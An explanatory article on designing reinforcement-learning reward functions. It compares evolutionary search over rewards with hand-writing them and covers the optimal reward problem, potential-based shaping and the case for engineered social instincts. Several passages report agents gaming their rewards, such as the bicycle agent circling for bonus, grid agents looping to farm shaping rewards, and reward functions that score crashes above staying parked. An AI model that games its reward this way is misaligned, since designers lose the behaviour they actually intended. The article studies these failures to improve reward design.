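# Evolving reward functions or writing them by hand, and the case for human-designed social instincts in AI

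## Reward functions and the two nested loops

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number that rates how things are going. Over many repetitions, it comes to favour actions that bring higher numbers. The rule that produces the numbers is called the reward function. The learning method doesn't include one, so programmers usually write it themselves. Alternatively, a computer can train many agents under different reward functions and keep the functions that work best, a procedure modelled on biological evolution. Since evolution gave humans compassion, guilt and a desire for others' approval, some people have wondered whether a similar search could give AI systems the same traits.

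### An agent and its reward

Reversi (also sold as Othello) is a two-player board game. A good reward function for it can be as simple as +1 if the agent wins and −1 if it loses. An untrained agent plays more or less at random and wins occasionally. The learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the agent's internal numbers so that the kinds of moves that preceded wins become more likely and the kinds that preceded losses become less likely. After many thousands of games, the agent plays well. Its way of choosing a move in any position is its policy, and the whole process from random play to good play is a training run.

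In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, describes what happens if the rewards for winning and losing are swapped for AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. With the ordinary reward, AlphaZero gets better and better at winning. With the reversed reward, it gets better and better at losing, until it is superhuman at a different game, which Byrnes calls "Anti-Reversi". The learning algorithm, the board and the amount of practice are the same in both runs.

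So a very small part of the source code has a very large influence on what the agent does. Byrnes complains that the field neglects this part, and that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Singh, Lewis and Barto had already observed in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that the standard theory doesn't specify the source and nature of rewards, and they proposed to fill this gap by placing reward in an evolutionary setting.

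### The inner loop and the outer loop

Their proposal is easiest to follow in an experiment that Barto, Singh and Lewis describe in full in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*. The world is a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. Two of the four corners each contain a box. A closed box always contains food, but the food is live prey. When the agent opens a box, the box stays half-open for one time step, and the prey escapes unless the agent eats it at the next step. An open box has a one in ten chance of closing at each step. After eating, the agent is sated for one step and then hungry again.

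The agent learns by a standard method called Q-learning. It keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every pair of a situation s and an action a. The entry estimates how much reward will follow in the long run if the agent takes that action there. After every step the agent corrects the entry that it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) ]

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over all actions b available in it. The step size α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The discount γ, 0.99 in this experiment, makes later reward count for slightly less than immediate reward. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it tries one at random. The inner loop is this learning process, run for one agent's lifetime with a fixed reward function.

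The outer loop wraps around it and has four steps.

1. Choose a reward function. In the boxes world each candidate assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes. It ignores where the agent is standing.
2. Train an agent under it. The program draws one of the six possible placements of the boxes, fills the Q table with tiny random numbers, and lets the agent live out its life.
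3. Measure the trained agent's fitness. The fitness function here is a count of meals. The program repeats the training in a number of sampled worlds and averages the counts, since one lucky placement of the boxes would prove little.
4. Change the reward function and go back to step 2.

Barto and colleagues used this loop to test 54,000 reward functions. They scored each candidate under several settings of α and ε and kept its best result, so that no reward function would score badly merely because the agent had learned too fast or explored too little. Their method for step 4 was crude. They laid a coarse grid over the possible rewards and tried nearly all of it. An evolutionary search would instead make small random changes to the better candidates and discard the worse ones. Other methods exist, but the rest of the loop stays the same whichever one is used.

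Fitness and reward are separate quantities. The agent never receives its fitness score. It learns from r alone, and only the outer search uses the count of meals. The discount γ also applies only to the agent's learning, so a late meal adds as much to fitness as an early one. One candidate reward function translates fitness directly into reward, by rewarding the agent more for being sated than for being hungry, but the search may select a different one.

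The two loops also capture different kinds of knowledge. A reward function has to work in all six worlds, so it can only reflect what they have in common, such as the fact that food comes out of boxes. Each agent must learn where the boxes are in its own world during its lifetime, and it stores what it learns in the Q table.

### The biological version

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues compare the two loops to animal evolution and learning. Evolution is the outer loop, an animal's lifetime of learning is the inner loop, and reproductive success takes the place of the fitness function. The reward function corresponds to what psychologists call primary rewards. Food is rewarding and pain is punishing from birth because evolution made them so. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution also built in a reward for exploration. Monkeys will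 press a bar for the chance to look out of a window, and infants start exploring so soon after birth that they can hardly have learned that exploring leads to food.

In an animal, every reward signal arises inside the body, although the usual textbook diagram shows reward coming from the environment. Food is outside the body, but whether eating it registers as good depends on the animal's neurons and on how hungry it already is.

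In *Two subsystems*, part of his series on brain-like AI, Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, more than 90% of the brain's volume, starts out producing useless output and improves with experience. The Steering Subsystem, roughly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not learn in this way, and it sends the reward signals. Byrnes calls the components of this built-in reward function innate drives. In an example he admits is oversimplified, he argues that humans and squirrels have vaguely similar learning machinery, and that humans learn to pursue social standing and squirrels to bury nuts largely because they receive reward for different things. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses the division and describes the steering part as determining the task that the learning part has to learn.

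Innate drives are different from goals. Nobody has an innate drive to get out of debt, since the brainstem has no concept of debt; that goal develops from drives and a great deal of learning. Drives and goals can also conflict, as Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* illustrates with a highly addictive drug. The brain's reward function would rate taking the drug as good, yet many people refuse to try it because they foresee the addiction and do not want it. Similarly, a programmer who writes an agent's reward function can influence what the agent comes to want but cannot dictate it.

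The analogy is useful but loose in several places. The genome specifies more than rewards. Mice appear to have a brainstem circuit that detects a bird overhead and triggers running without any learning, and Byrnes lists goosebumps and vomiting among the other behaviours that the genome specifies directly. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has no such reflexes. A genome also does not closely resemble source code. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) argue that "blueprint" and "program" are poor metaphors for how genes indirectly give rise to an organism. They propose thinking of the genome as encoding a generative model, a compressed description from which development produces the body.

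Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all. Byrnes concedes this, but attributes much of the dispute to definitions. In his view, the brain does not run any of the algorithms in current computer science papers, but it does fit the older, broader sense of the term in psychology, which is roughly that animals repeat what was rewarded. Nature also has no step 3, because animals either leave descendants or don't, and no one measures them to decide whether to keep their genes. In a computer, somebody has to write the fitness function, so an outer loop moves the human author's work from the reward to the fitness function and never removes the author entirely.

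### How much the search designs

People use "evolving the reward function" for projects of very different ambition, and a good deal of confusion follows.

The most modest use of the outer loop is tuning. A programmer decides that a robot's reward will be, say, w₁ times the distance covered, minus w₂ times the energy used, minus w₃ times the damage taken, and the outer loop tries out values for the three weights. The programmer has already decided what is good and what is bad, so the search determines only how much each counts relative to the others.

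A more ambitious project is to search for the reward function itself, while keeping a human-written learning algorithm fixed. In the boxes experiment, for example, the programmers did not specify that being sated is better than being hungry, or that an open box has any value, and the search could assign a positive or negative value to either. The distinction between this and tuning is blurred, because Barto and colleagues chose which features the reward could depend on, and their candidates might be described as just long lists of weights. A reasonable test is whether the search can find a reward for something the programmer had not thought worth rewarding.

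Evolution from scratch is at the far end, where the outer loop designs the whole agent, including its learning algorithm and reward function. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes identifies this case by asking whether the outer loop is the "lead designer" of the AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with the broad competence of a human). The outer loop is the lead designer if it determines fundamentally what the algorithm is and how it operates, rather than only adjusting a few settings in an algorithm that people wrote and can read. The programmers may then be unable to say how the agent learns. It could contain a reinforcement learner with its own internal reward function, and they might not know about either.

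Byrnes does not expect anyone to build AGI through an evolutionary search. He thinks the search would take far too much computation and leave programmers with less control over the AGI's goals. He instead proposes an analogy, which he first called "genome = code" and later "genome = ML code" (ML for machine learning). The genome corresponds to the code repository that engineers write to train an agent, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the trained agent. Engineers take over evolution's role by writing both the learning algorithm and the reward function.

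Much of the disagreement between the two pictures is about what an ordinary training run corresponds to. People who see AI development as a rerun of evolution compare training to natural selection and the trained network to the brain that selection produced. Byrnes compares training to childhood, and evolution to the earlier work of programmers writing the code. He doesn't object to outer loops as such, and considers it entirely plausible that AGI developers will use them to set learning rates and similar parameters. But his two pictures are extremes. Someone can completely reject evolution from scratch and still want a search to find the reward function for a hand-written learner, so an argument against evolution from scratch does not automatically count against that kind of search.

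### Two questions

Whether to write reward functions or search for them is therefore partly an engineering question about which method yields better rewards for the resources it uses. Experiments can largely answer this question, because researchers can measure both the fitness of the trained agents and the computing time.

The other question is which method should supply an AI's regard for other people. Byrnes considers social instincts an optional part of a Steering Subsystem. An AI could be highly capable without them, and he thinks it will lack them unless developers work out how they operate and decide to include them. He also takes humans as proof that some reward functions lead to compassion, at least some of the time. People who would evolve social instincts start from the same fact, but they want to repeat the process that produced human kindness, using agents that have to live alongside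 one another. Byrnes would instead study the social instincts humans already have and write a reward function based on what he finds.

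## Why the best reward to learn from can differ from the designer's goal

In the boxes experiment, the goal was for the agent to eat as much as possible. The best of the 54,000 candidate reward functions made opening boxes worthwhile as well as eating, although opening a box doesn't add to the count of meals. It did better than the candidates that rewarded only eating, which a designer with that goal would naturally choose.

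### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues defined the general form of this search in 2009, and in 2010 they wrote it as a formula. Slightly condensed, it is:

r* = arg max over r ∈ R of 𝔼[ F(h) ], with E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

A history h is the record of everything one agent observed and did in its life. The fitness function F turns that record into a single number, such as the count of meals. A is the agent with its learning algorithm and settings, and A(r) is the same agent when it learns from the reward function r. The program draws an environment E at random from a distribution P, which in the boxes world gives each of the six placements the same chance. Chance also affects what happens within a lifetime, so the same agent in the same environment can have many different histories, and ⟨A(r), E⟩ is the distribution over them. 𝔼 is the average over both environments and histories.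 R is the set of reward functions under consideration, and "arg max" picks the one with the highest average fitness. That one is r*, the optimal reward function, and finding it is the optimal reward problem.

The fitness-based reward translates fitness directly, and its sum over a whole lifetime is F(h). If R includes this reward, r* cannot do worse, because r* is by definition the best reward in R. Only experiments can show whether r* does better, and by how much. Singh and colleagues don't claim to find r* itself, which is usually infeasible, and instead use the best candidate their search finds.

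Unusually, the definition includes the agent, so no reward function is good or bad in general. As Bratman, Singh and colleagues point out in *Strong Mitigation* (2012), the best choice depends on the agent, the environment and the designer's objective together, so a reward that suits one learner may be useless to a cleverer one.

### Water, boxes and worms

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh and colleagues first tested this on an agent that gets both hungry and thirsty. It lives for 75,000 steps in the same four-room grid as the boxes agent, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieves hunger for one step. After the agent drinks, its thirst has a one in ten chance of returning at each step. Fitness goes up by one for each step the agent is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness directly, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty.

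Each of the 3,240 candidate reward functions gave one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being neither, and 1.0 for being only thirsty. A meal satisfies the agent's hunger for only one step, so the agent is rarely in the last two states. The 0.04 gap between the first two therefore matters most, and it acts as a small penalty for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included such a penalty, and fitness peaked when the penalty was exactly 0.04. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life, but they made drinking so attractive that it didn't eat often enough.

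An agent with a fitness-based reward can in principle learn that water leads to food, because Q-learning gradually passes the value of a meal back to the situations that came before it. With unlimited time in an unchanging world, the agent would learn the best possible policy. The penalty for thirst saves time by making water matter from the start.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it can change how well an agent learns. In the experiment, a reward of 1 for being fed and 0 for being hungry did very poorly, although in theory it should do as well as one that makes hunger slightly negative. Singh and colleagues' likely explanation is that the Q table starts out near zero. If each hungry step brings a small negative reward, the actions the agent has tried soon have negative entries, so the untried ones look better and the agent works its way through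 them. A reward of zero for hunger doesn't give it this push to explore.

In a harsher version of the boxes experiment, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so no agent could gain any fitness in that half. The best reward function penalized an ordinary hungry step by 0.05 but a hungry step with a box half-open by only 0.01, so agents spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they already knew how to open boxes and began eating at nearly their full rate, running back and forth between the two boxes. Agents with the best fitness-based reward first had to learn that boxes were worth opening, and afterwards they mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close.

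Singh and colleagues added a third experiment in 2010, which had the most dramatic results. A bird lives in a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square. It learns a model of the world from experience, plans with that model at every step, and wrongly assumes that what it currently observes is all it needs to know.

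Each candidate reward function combined two terms. The first rewarded eating, and the second was a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. The bonus was therefore larger for actions the bird hadn't taken there recently. A bonus like this, which the agent computes from its own history, is an intrinsic reward. Averaged across 200 sampled environments, a bird with the fitness-based reward ate 1.086 worms over a life of 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.51. The best reward function put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on the bonus, and birds with that function ate an average of 408.70 worms.

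The bird rewarded only for worms did worse than chance because its model kept predicting worms wherever it had once found one, so it stopped looking elsewhere. The bonus kept the bird moving through all three corridors, even though the model still predicted worms in the wrong places. Comparing the two birds somewhat overstates the bonus's benefit, since the bird without it was close to helpless. Measured against random movement, the gain is still large, at a factor of nearly seven.

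Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp distinction between rewards for play or curiosity and rewards for food. Both exist because they raised fitness. Eating is more closely tied to reproductive success than play is, but it too only predicts that success.

### Why a limited learner needs different rewards

The three experiments have the same explanation, which an invented example can illustrate. An agent lives for 60 steps, and its fitness is the food it eats. It can pick up a crumb worth 1 every two steps, or walk five steps to a meal worth 10. It looks two steps ahead and chooses whatever brings the most reward in those two steps.

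Suppose the agent is rewarded only for food. Two steps spent on a crumb bring 1, and two steps towards the meal bring nothing, so it takes the crumb. It makes the same choice each time and eats 30 crumbs in its life, for a fitness of 30. Now suppose every step towards the meal also brings a reward of 0.6. Two such steps bring 1.2, more than the crumb does, so the agent sets off and keeps going until the meal comes into view. It eats 12 meals, for a fitness of 120. The bonus doesn't count as fitness and only makes up for the three steps of foresight that the agent lacks.

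An agent that sees five steps ahead needs no bonus, because it compares a meal worth 10 with the two crumbs it could collect in the same time and walks to the meal. The bonus that a more short-sighted agent needs depends on how far ahead it sees. It must be more than 0.5 per step for an agent that sees two steps ahead, and more than a third per step for one that sees three.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) ran a real experiment like this in the worm world. They let the bird see the worm, varied how many steps ahead it could plan, and searched for the best reward at each depth. At depth 0 the bird moves at random whatever its reward, so no reward helped. At depth 8 it could plan all the way to a worm from anywhere in the grid, and the plain reward for worms was already optimal. At the depths in between, a bonus for doing things it hadn't done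 recently helped greatly, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal.

Limited perception, like short sight, can make the best reward differ from the designer's goal. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent passes through a dark room in which it cannot tell two squares apart. When rewarded only for worms, it kept going in and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted some chance of emerging on the other side. It found 0.0138 worms per step. The best reward function penalised actions whose outcomes the agent's model predicted badly. With this penalty, the agent walked around the room and found 0.0895 worms per step, against 0.0903 for a nearly ideal agent. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues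 cite, argue similarly that wanting food and sex is useful to people, in evolutionary terms, because they don't fully understand how the world works. Someone who did would do best by wanting only as many descendants as possible.

A designer could instead improve the agent. When the bird in the worm world cannot see the worm, an agent that remembers which corridors it has checked finds 0.1153 worms per step, whereas the forgetful bird with the best reward finds 0.0745. Better memory therefore helps more than a better reward here, if the designer has the resources to provide it. The 2009 and 2010 experiments also ignored the computing needed to search for a reward. Bratman and colleagues use the term weak mitigation when a helpful reward function exists, however much computing it took to find. Strong mitigation requires that the designer still benefits overall once the computing used in the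 search is counted. They built agents that look for a better reward while they act, using methods that include the gradient-based one from *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010). In a small foraging world, these agents did better than agents that used the extra time to plan further ahead with the original reward, but only when the time limit was below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. Above that limit, planning further ahead was better.

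### What people still have to specify

Search spared the programmers from having to work out in advance that a thirst fine of 0.04 would beat one of 0.1. That helps because a count of meals is much easier to write down than the incentives that lead a particular learner to eat well. A well-known textbook by Sutton and Barto advises designers to use the reward to communicate what they want, not how to achieve it. Evolved rewards break this rule, since the thirst fine contains knowledge about how to get food. Singh and colleagues, who include Barto, still consider the rule good advice for people who write rewards by intuition, and they credit extensive search for the exceptions that worked.

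But the programmers still had to write the fitness function. Bratman and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal reward problem starts with an objective the designer already knows. Singh and colleagues describe eating as a surrogate for reproductive success, and say they could just as well have used procreation.

Singh and colleagues also chose the environments. In one, they set boxes to stay open for ten steps on average, longer than the walk between two boxes, so that running between boxes would be better than waiting at one. If boxes had closed after two or three steps, waiting would have been better, and the search would presumably have settled on a different reward. In the worm world, they supplied the idea of a bonus for neglected actions because they expected constant exploration to help, and the search found the weights.

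An evolved reward can therefore do harm when the world changes. If the meals in the crumb example shrink from 10 to 1, the agent with the bonus still prefers 1.2 to 1, keeps walking to the meals, and ends its life with 12 instead of 30. An agent with five steps of foresight and no bonus would switch to crumbs.

How badly this turns out depends on what the reward refers to. Sorg and colleagues took the reward function they had optimised for the dark room and used it in a different world, where a fan blows the agent away from the worm and the agent's model again makes a wrong assumption. With this reward the agent got 0.0782 worms per step, close to the 0.0806 it got with a reward optimised for the fan world and well above the 0.0335 it got with the plain reward for worms. Avoiding situations that its model predicted badly helped the agent in both worlds, because the model had the same kind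 of flaw in both. The two worlds are tiny and alike, so this is only modest evidence that evolved rewards can work in worlds they weren't optimised for.

### A slow measure that corrects a fast one

One argument is that the outer loop makes mistakes in the reward less dangerous. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern describes many systems as two nested optimisation processes. The outer one is slow and wasteful but selects on what really matters, such as death or bankruptcy. The inner one learns quickly from signals that may be misleading.

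Gwern imagines a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions of decisions and gets a single yes or no at the end, which is far too little to learn from. So companies use internal measures, such as the number of daily users, which provide plentiful and quick feedback but may have little to do with profit. If a company follows these measures into unprofitable habits, it eventually goes bankrupt and others replace it.

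Gwern's example from AI is a team of agents that DeepMind trained in 2018 to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake. Within a match, each agent learned from points for events such as capturing a flag. An agent could collect plenty of points and still lose, for instance by neglecting its teammates. So an outer loop compared 30 agents by whether they won, and replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. Among other things, the copies differed in how many points each event was worth. Agents whose point values taught them bad habits lost matches and were replaced, which removed those values from the population.

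The correction can be slow. Gwern notes that a large corporation like Sears may take decades to die. The correction also works only between competitors, so an agent with a faulty reward keeps learning from that reward until the outer loop replaces the agent. If the developers have stopped the outer loop and released the agent, nothing replaces it.

A more serious limitation is that the outer measure has to be, in Gwern's word, "uncheatable". Bankruptcy comes close, and so does winning a match if winning is all the designers want. Most fitness functions for an AI would be proxies for something harder to measure. The outer loop selects only on the proxy, so it keeps whichever reward functions score best, including any that do so by sacrificing the real aim.

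Suppose, for example, that the programmers in the boxes experiment had been unable to observe meals and had instead measured how long both boxes stayed open. A search guided by that measure would have picked a reward function under which the agents didn't take the time to eat. Singh and colleagues found several such functions, and they kept the boxes open even longer than the best reward did. The measure would still have looked sensible, because agents with the best reward kept both boxes open far longer than agents with the fitness-based one. Researchers use the term specification gaming for scoring well on a written measure without doing what its author wanted. A larger search would not help, since testing more candidates gives more chances of finding one that does this. Adding a third loop to correct the fitness function would not help either, because someone would have to write the measure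 for that loop too.

Meals are easy to count, but to evolve kindness, a programmer would have to measure it by something observable, such as how often agents share food. The search would then favour any reward that raised that number.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, measured a similar failure inside a single agent. Their agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid, and a simulated caregiver rewards it for reaching a green square while a neural network learns to predict those rewards. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves, and the agent then learns from the network's predictions. With a network trained on the full data, the agent went on reaching the square as reliably as one whose caregiver had stayed. When the network was trained on only a twelfth of that data, the agent's internal reward kept rising while it reached the square less and less often, because it had learned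 to move in loops that the network wrongly rated as good. The parallel is only partial, since the proxy here is a learned reward and not a fitness function, but in both cases optimisation continues after the true measure has gone.

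## Writing a reward function by hand

In most reinforcement learning projects, someone writes a reward function by hand, trains an agent with it, watches what the agent does, and rewrites it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

### Events, weights and hints

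The designer first decides which events matter and how to measure them. For a self-driving car, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress towards the destination, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger comfort, and effects on people outside the car. Leaving something out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. A car that is rewarded for progress but not for comfort may learn to accelerate and brake violently.

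The author then multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. The weights determine how many kilometres of progress make up for one collision. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would probably choose different weights, and Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a formula serves all of them.

A drive may last an hour, and much of its value depends on how it ends, so an untrained agent has little to learn from along the way. Designers therefore try to speed up learning through reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps, such as a small reward for staying near the centre of the lane. They then train the agent and adjust the reward function. Eight teams that had published work on learned driving told Knox and colleagues that they had each written a weighted sum, then changed its weights or terms until they were satisfied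 with how the agent drove.

### How an agent farms a bonus

Hints can lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal.

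Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small numerical example of the problem. Four places lie in a row, with the goal to the right of the last one. Each step between places gives a reward of −1, and entering the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the programmer adds a bonus of 3 for each step to the right. A step to the right then gives 2 and a step to the left gives −1, so the agent gains 1 every time it goes right and comes back. Without a time limit or a discount, another round trip before entering the goal always increases the total reward, so the agent never enters it.

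Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to write a bonus that an agent cannot farm like this. The programmer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher the closer the situation is to the goal. For a move from s to s′ the agent receives the bonus

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. In Klassen's example γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 from each place to the next. A step right still earns a bonus of 3, but a step left now loses 3.

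| Bonus | Step right | Step left | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 for each step right | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Potential-based | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the potential-based bonus, a round trip costs exactly what it cost before the programmer added anything.

The same cancellation happens on any path. The first bonus is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted by one step, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the Φ(s₁) terms cancel. Over T steps the discounted sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the programmer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that with a discount below 1, single steps around a loop can still give a bonus, even though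 the whole sum reduces to −Φ(s₀).

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the programmer knows more about the environment. That includes bonuses the agent can collect only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time milestone bonus cannot accumulate, but it may still change which route earns the most reward.

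### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem preserves the programmer's original reward, including its mistakes. It also applies only to the best possible policy, which a limited learner like the worm-hunting bird may never reach, and it doesn't guarantee faster learning.

How fast the agent learns depends on the potential. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding a potential-based bonus produces the same updates as leaving the bonus out and starting the Q table from the potentials. The potential is therefore an initial guess about how good each situation is. An accurate guess leaves the agent little to learn, but *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad one can slow learning without limit.

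Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the choice of potential affects learning. Their agent crosses a 9 × 9 grid and sees only the squares near it. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap lies between the agent and the goal, and stepping into lava ends the episode. They compared a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal, where the straight line often runs into the lava, with one based on the shortest path through the gap. Each condition had ten training runs. With the wider of two fields of view, the agent's success rate averaged 84% over training with the path-based potential, 56% with no bonus, and 45% with the straight-line potential. The difference between the last two was not reliable.

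With the straight-line potential, more episodes also ended in lava early on, 53% in the first 500,000 steps compared with 23% with no bonus. Both potentials were negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where the theorem requires zero. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava raised the straight-line potential from about −0.5 to 0, earning a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, ending in lava earns less than reaching the goal, because the bonuses add up to the same total either way and only the goal brings the task's own reward, but an agent that has barely begun to learn responds to the rewards for individual steps.

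Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried an ordinary bonus, which rewarded getting closer but did not penalize moving away. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned to reach the goal, and nearly all of their test episodes ended in loops. The potential-based bonus could also hurt learning. In an easier task, with walls instead of lava and the narrower view, 3 of 10 runs with the path-based potential never learned, although all 10 runs without a bonus did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one explanation, which failed, and leave the cause open. Both tasks are very small, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that bonuses with the same best policy produced such different agents.

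### How well people do it

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on learned driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They were confident that 13 used reward shaping. They studied eight of those closely, and none separated the hints from the true reward or discussed a guarantee like Ng's. The reward in one paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. In another paper, on a racing game, the researchers themselves noticed that their cars missed the ideal racing line because the reward kept them near the middle of the track.

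Knox and colleagues also ran a test that needs only arithmetic. Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 20 for a crash, and the trip is 100 kilometres long. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 20 = 30, and a car that stays parked scores 0. Presumably nobody intended the crash to score higher. Knox and colleagues could do this calculation for nine published reward functions, and in seven of them the crash scored higher than staying parked.

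A reward function can pass this test and still reward dangerous driving. If the penalty in the invented example is 150, a crash halfway scores −100 and a completed trip scores 100, so a car that crashes on every second trip breaks even with one that never leaves the garage. Knox and colleagues worked out the break-even point for all nine functions. Under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 and still score at least as well as one that never drove.

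Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic crash penalty can teach an inexperienced agent never to move. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Their calculation leaves out the discount that nearly all the papers applied in training, and one of the nine functions came from the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Neither limitation does much to justify a reward function that scores a crash above staying parked.

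Booth and colleagues recruited 30 participants with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, and gave each an hour with a version of the hunger-and-thirst world. The first 12 worked on a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the other 18 got a 4 × 4 grid. Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. The aim was again to keep the agent fed for as many steps as possible.

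Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward function and checked whether it also kept the agent fed as much as possible. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions passed. Only 14 still passed when food and water were in opposite corners, so 53% of these experts had specified the wrong task. Poor learning cannot explain this, because the check used the best policy rather than a trained one.

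The participants' comments suggest that the cause was judging each situation on its own, when the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over many steps. Of the participants, 83% ranked situations from best to worst, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, as the best situation, and −1 for being hungry and thirsty, as the worst. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, because the participant thought it better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. Under these numbers the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. The agent collects 0.3 at every step there, whereas on the way to the food it risks becoming thirsty and getting −1 for each step back to the water. Almost all participants (97%) added hints, although every algorithm on offer could have learned from a plain reward for being fed.

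This is a stricter standard than the one in the optimal reward problem. A limited learner may do best with a reward function whose ideal policy is wrong, so some of the 16 failures could in principle have trained good agents, though the participants weren't aiming for that. An hour's work in a tiny grid is also weak evidence about how a team would do with months to spend on a robot. More recent studies have tested remedies instead of repeating the measurement. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) gave 11 practitioners a score for how well a reward function matches a stakeholder's preferences and asked them to choose between functions. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) had 11 practitioners tune weights from scratch, some with such a score and some without. These groups are too small to justify revising Booth's percentages.

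Established reward functions can also reward behavior their designers didn't want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the rewards for walking and crawling that come with HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and two human raters, both authors of the paper, found all nine unnatural. To check whether training had just happened to find odd solutions, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned comparable rewards. In another set of tasks, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

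### A search with a person in it

A person writing a reward function by trial and error carries out the same four steps as the outer loop in the boxes experiment. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people sometimes jokingly call this "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The fitness function is often just that person's impression of whether the agent is behaving well.

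People try far fewer reward functions than a computer does. Booth's participants tried an average of 4.1 each, whereas Barto and colleagues tested 54,000. But a person can choose the next one for a reason. Half of the participants pointed to a specific mistake before at least one of their changes, such as a penalty that the agent would keep receiving all the way back to the water.

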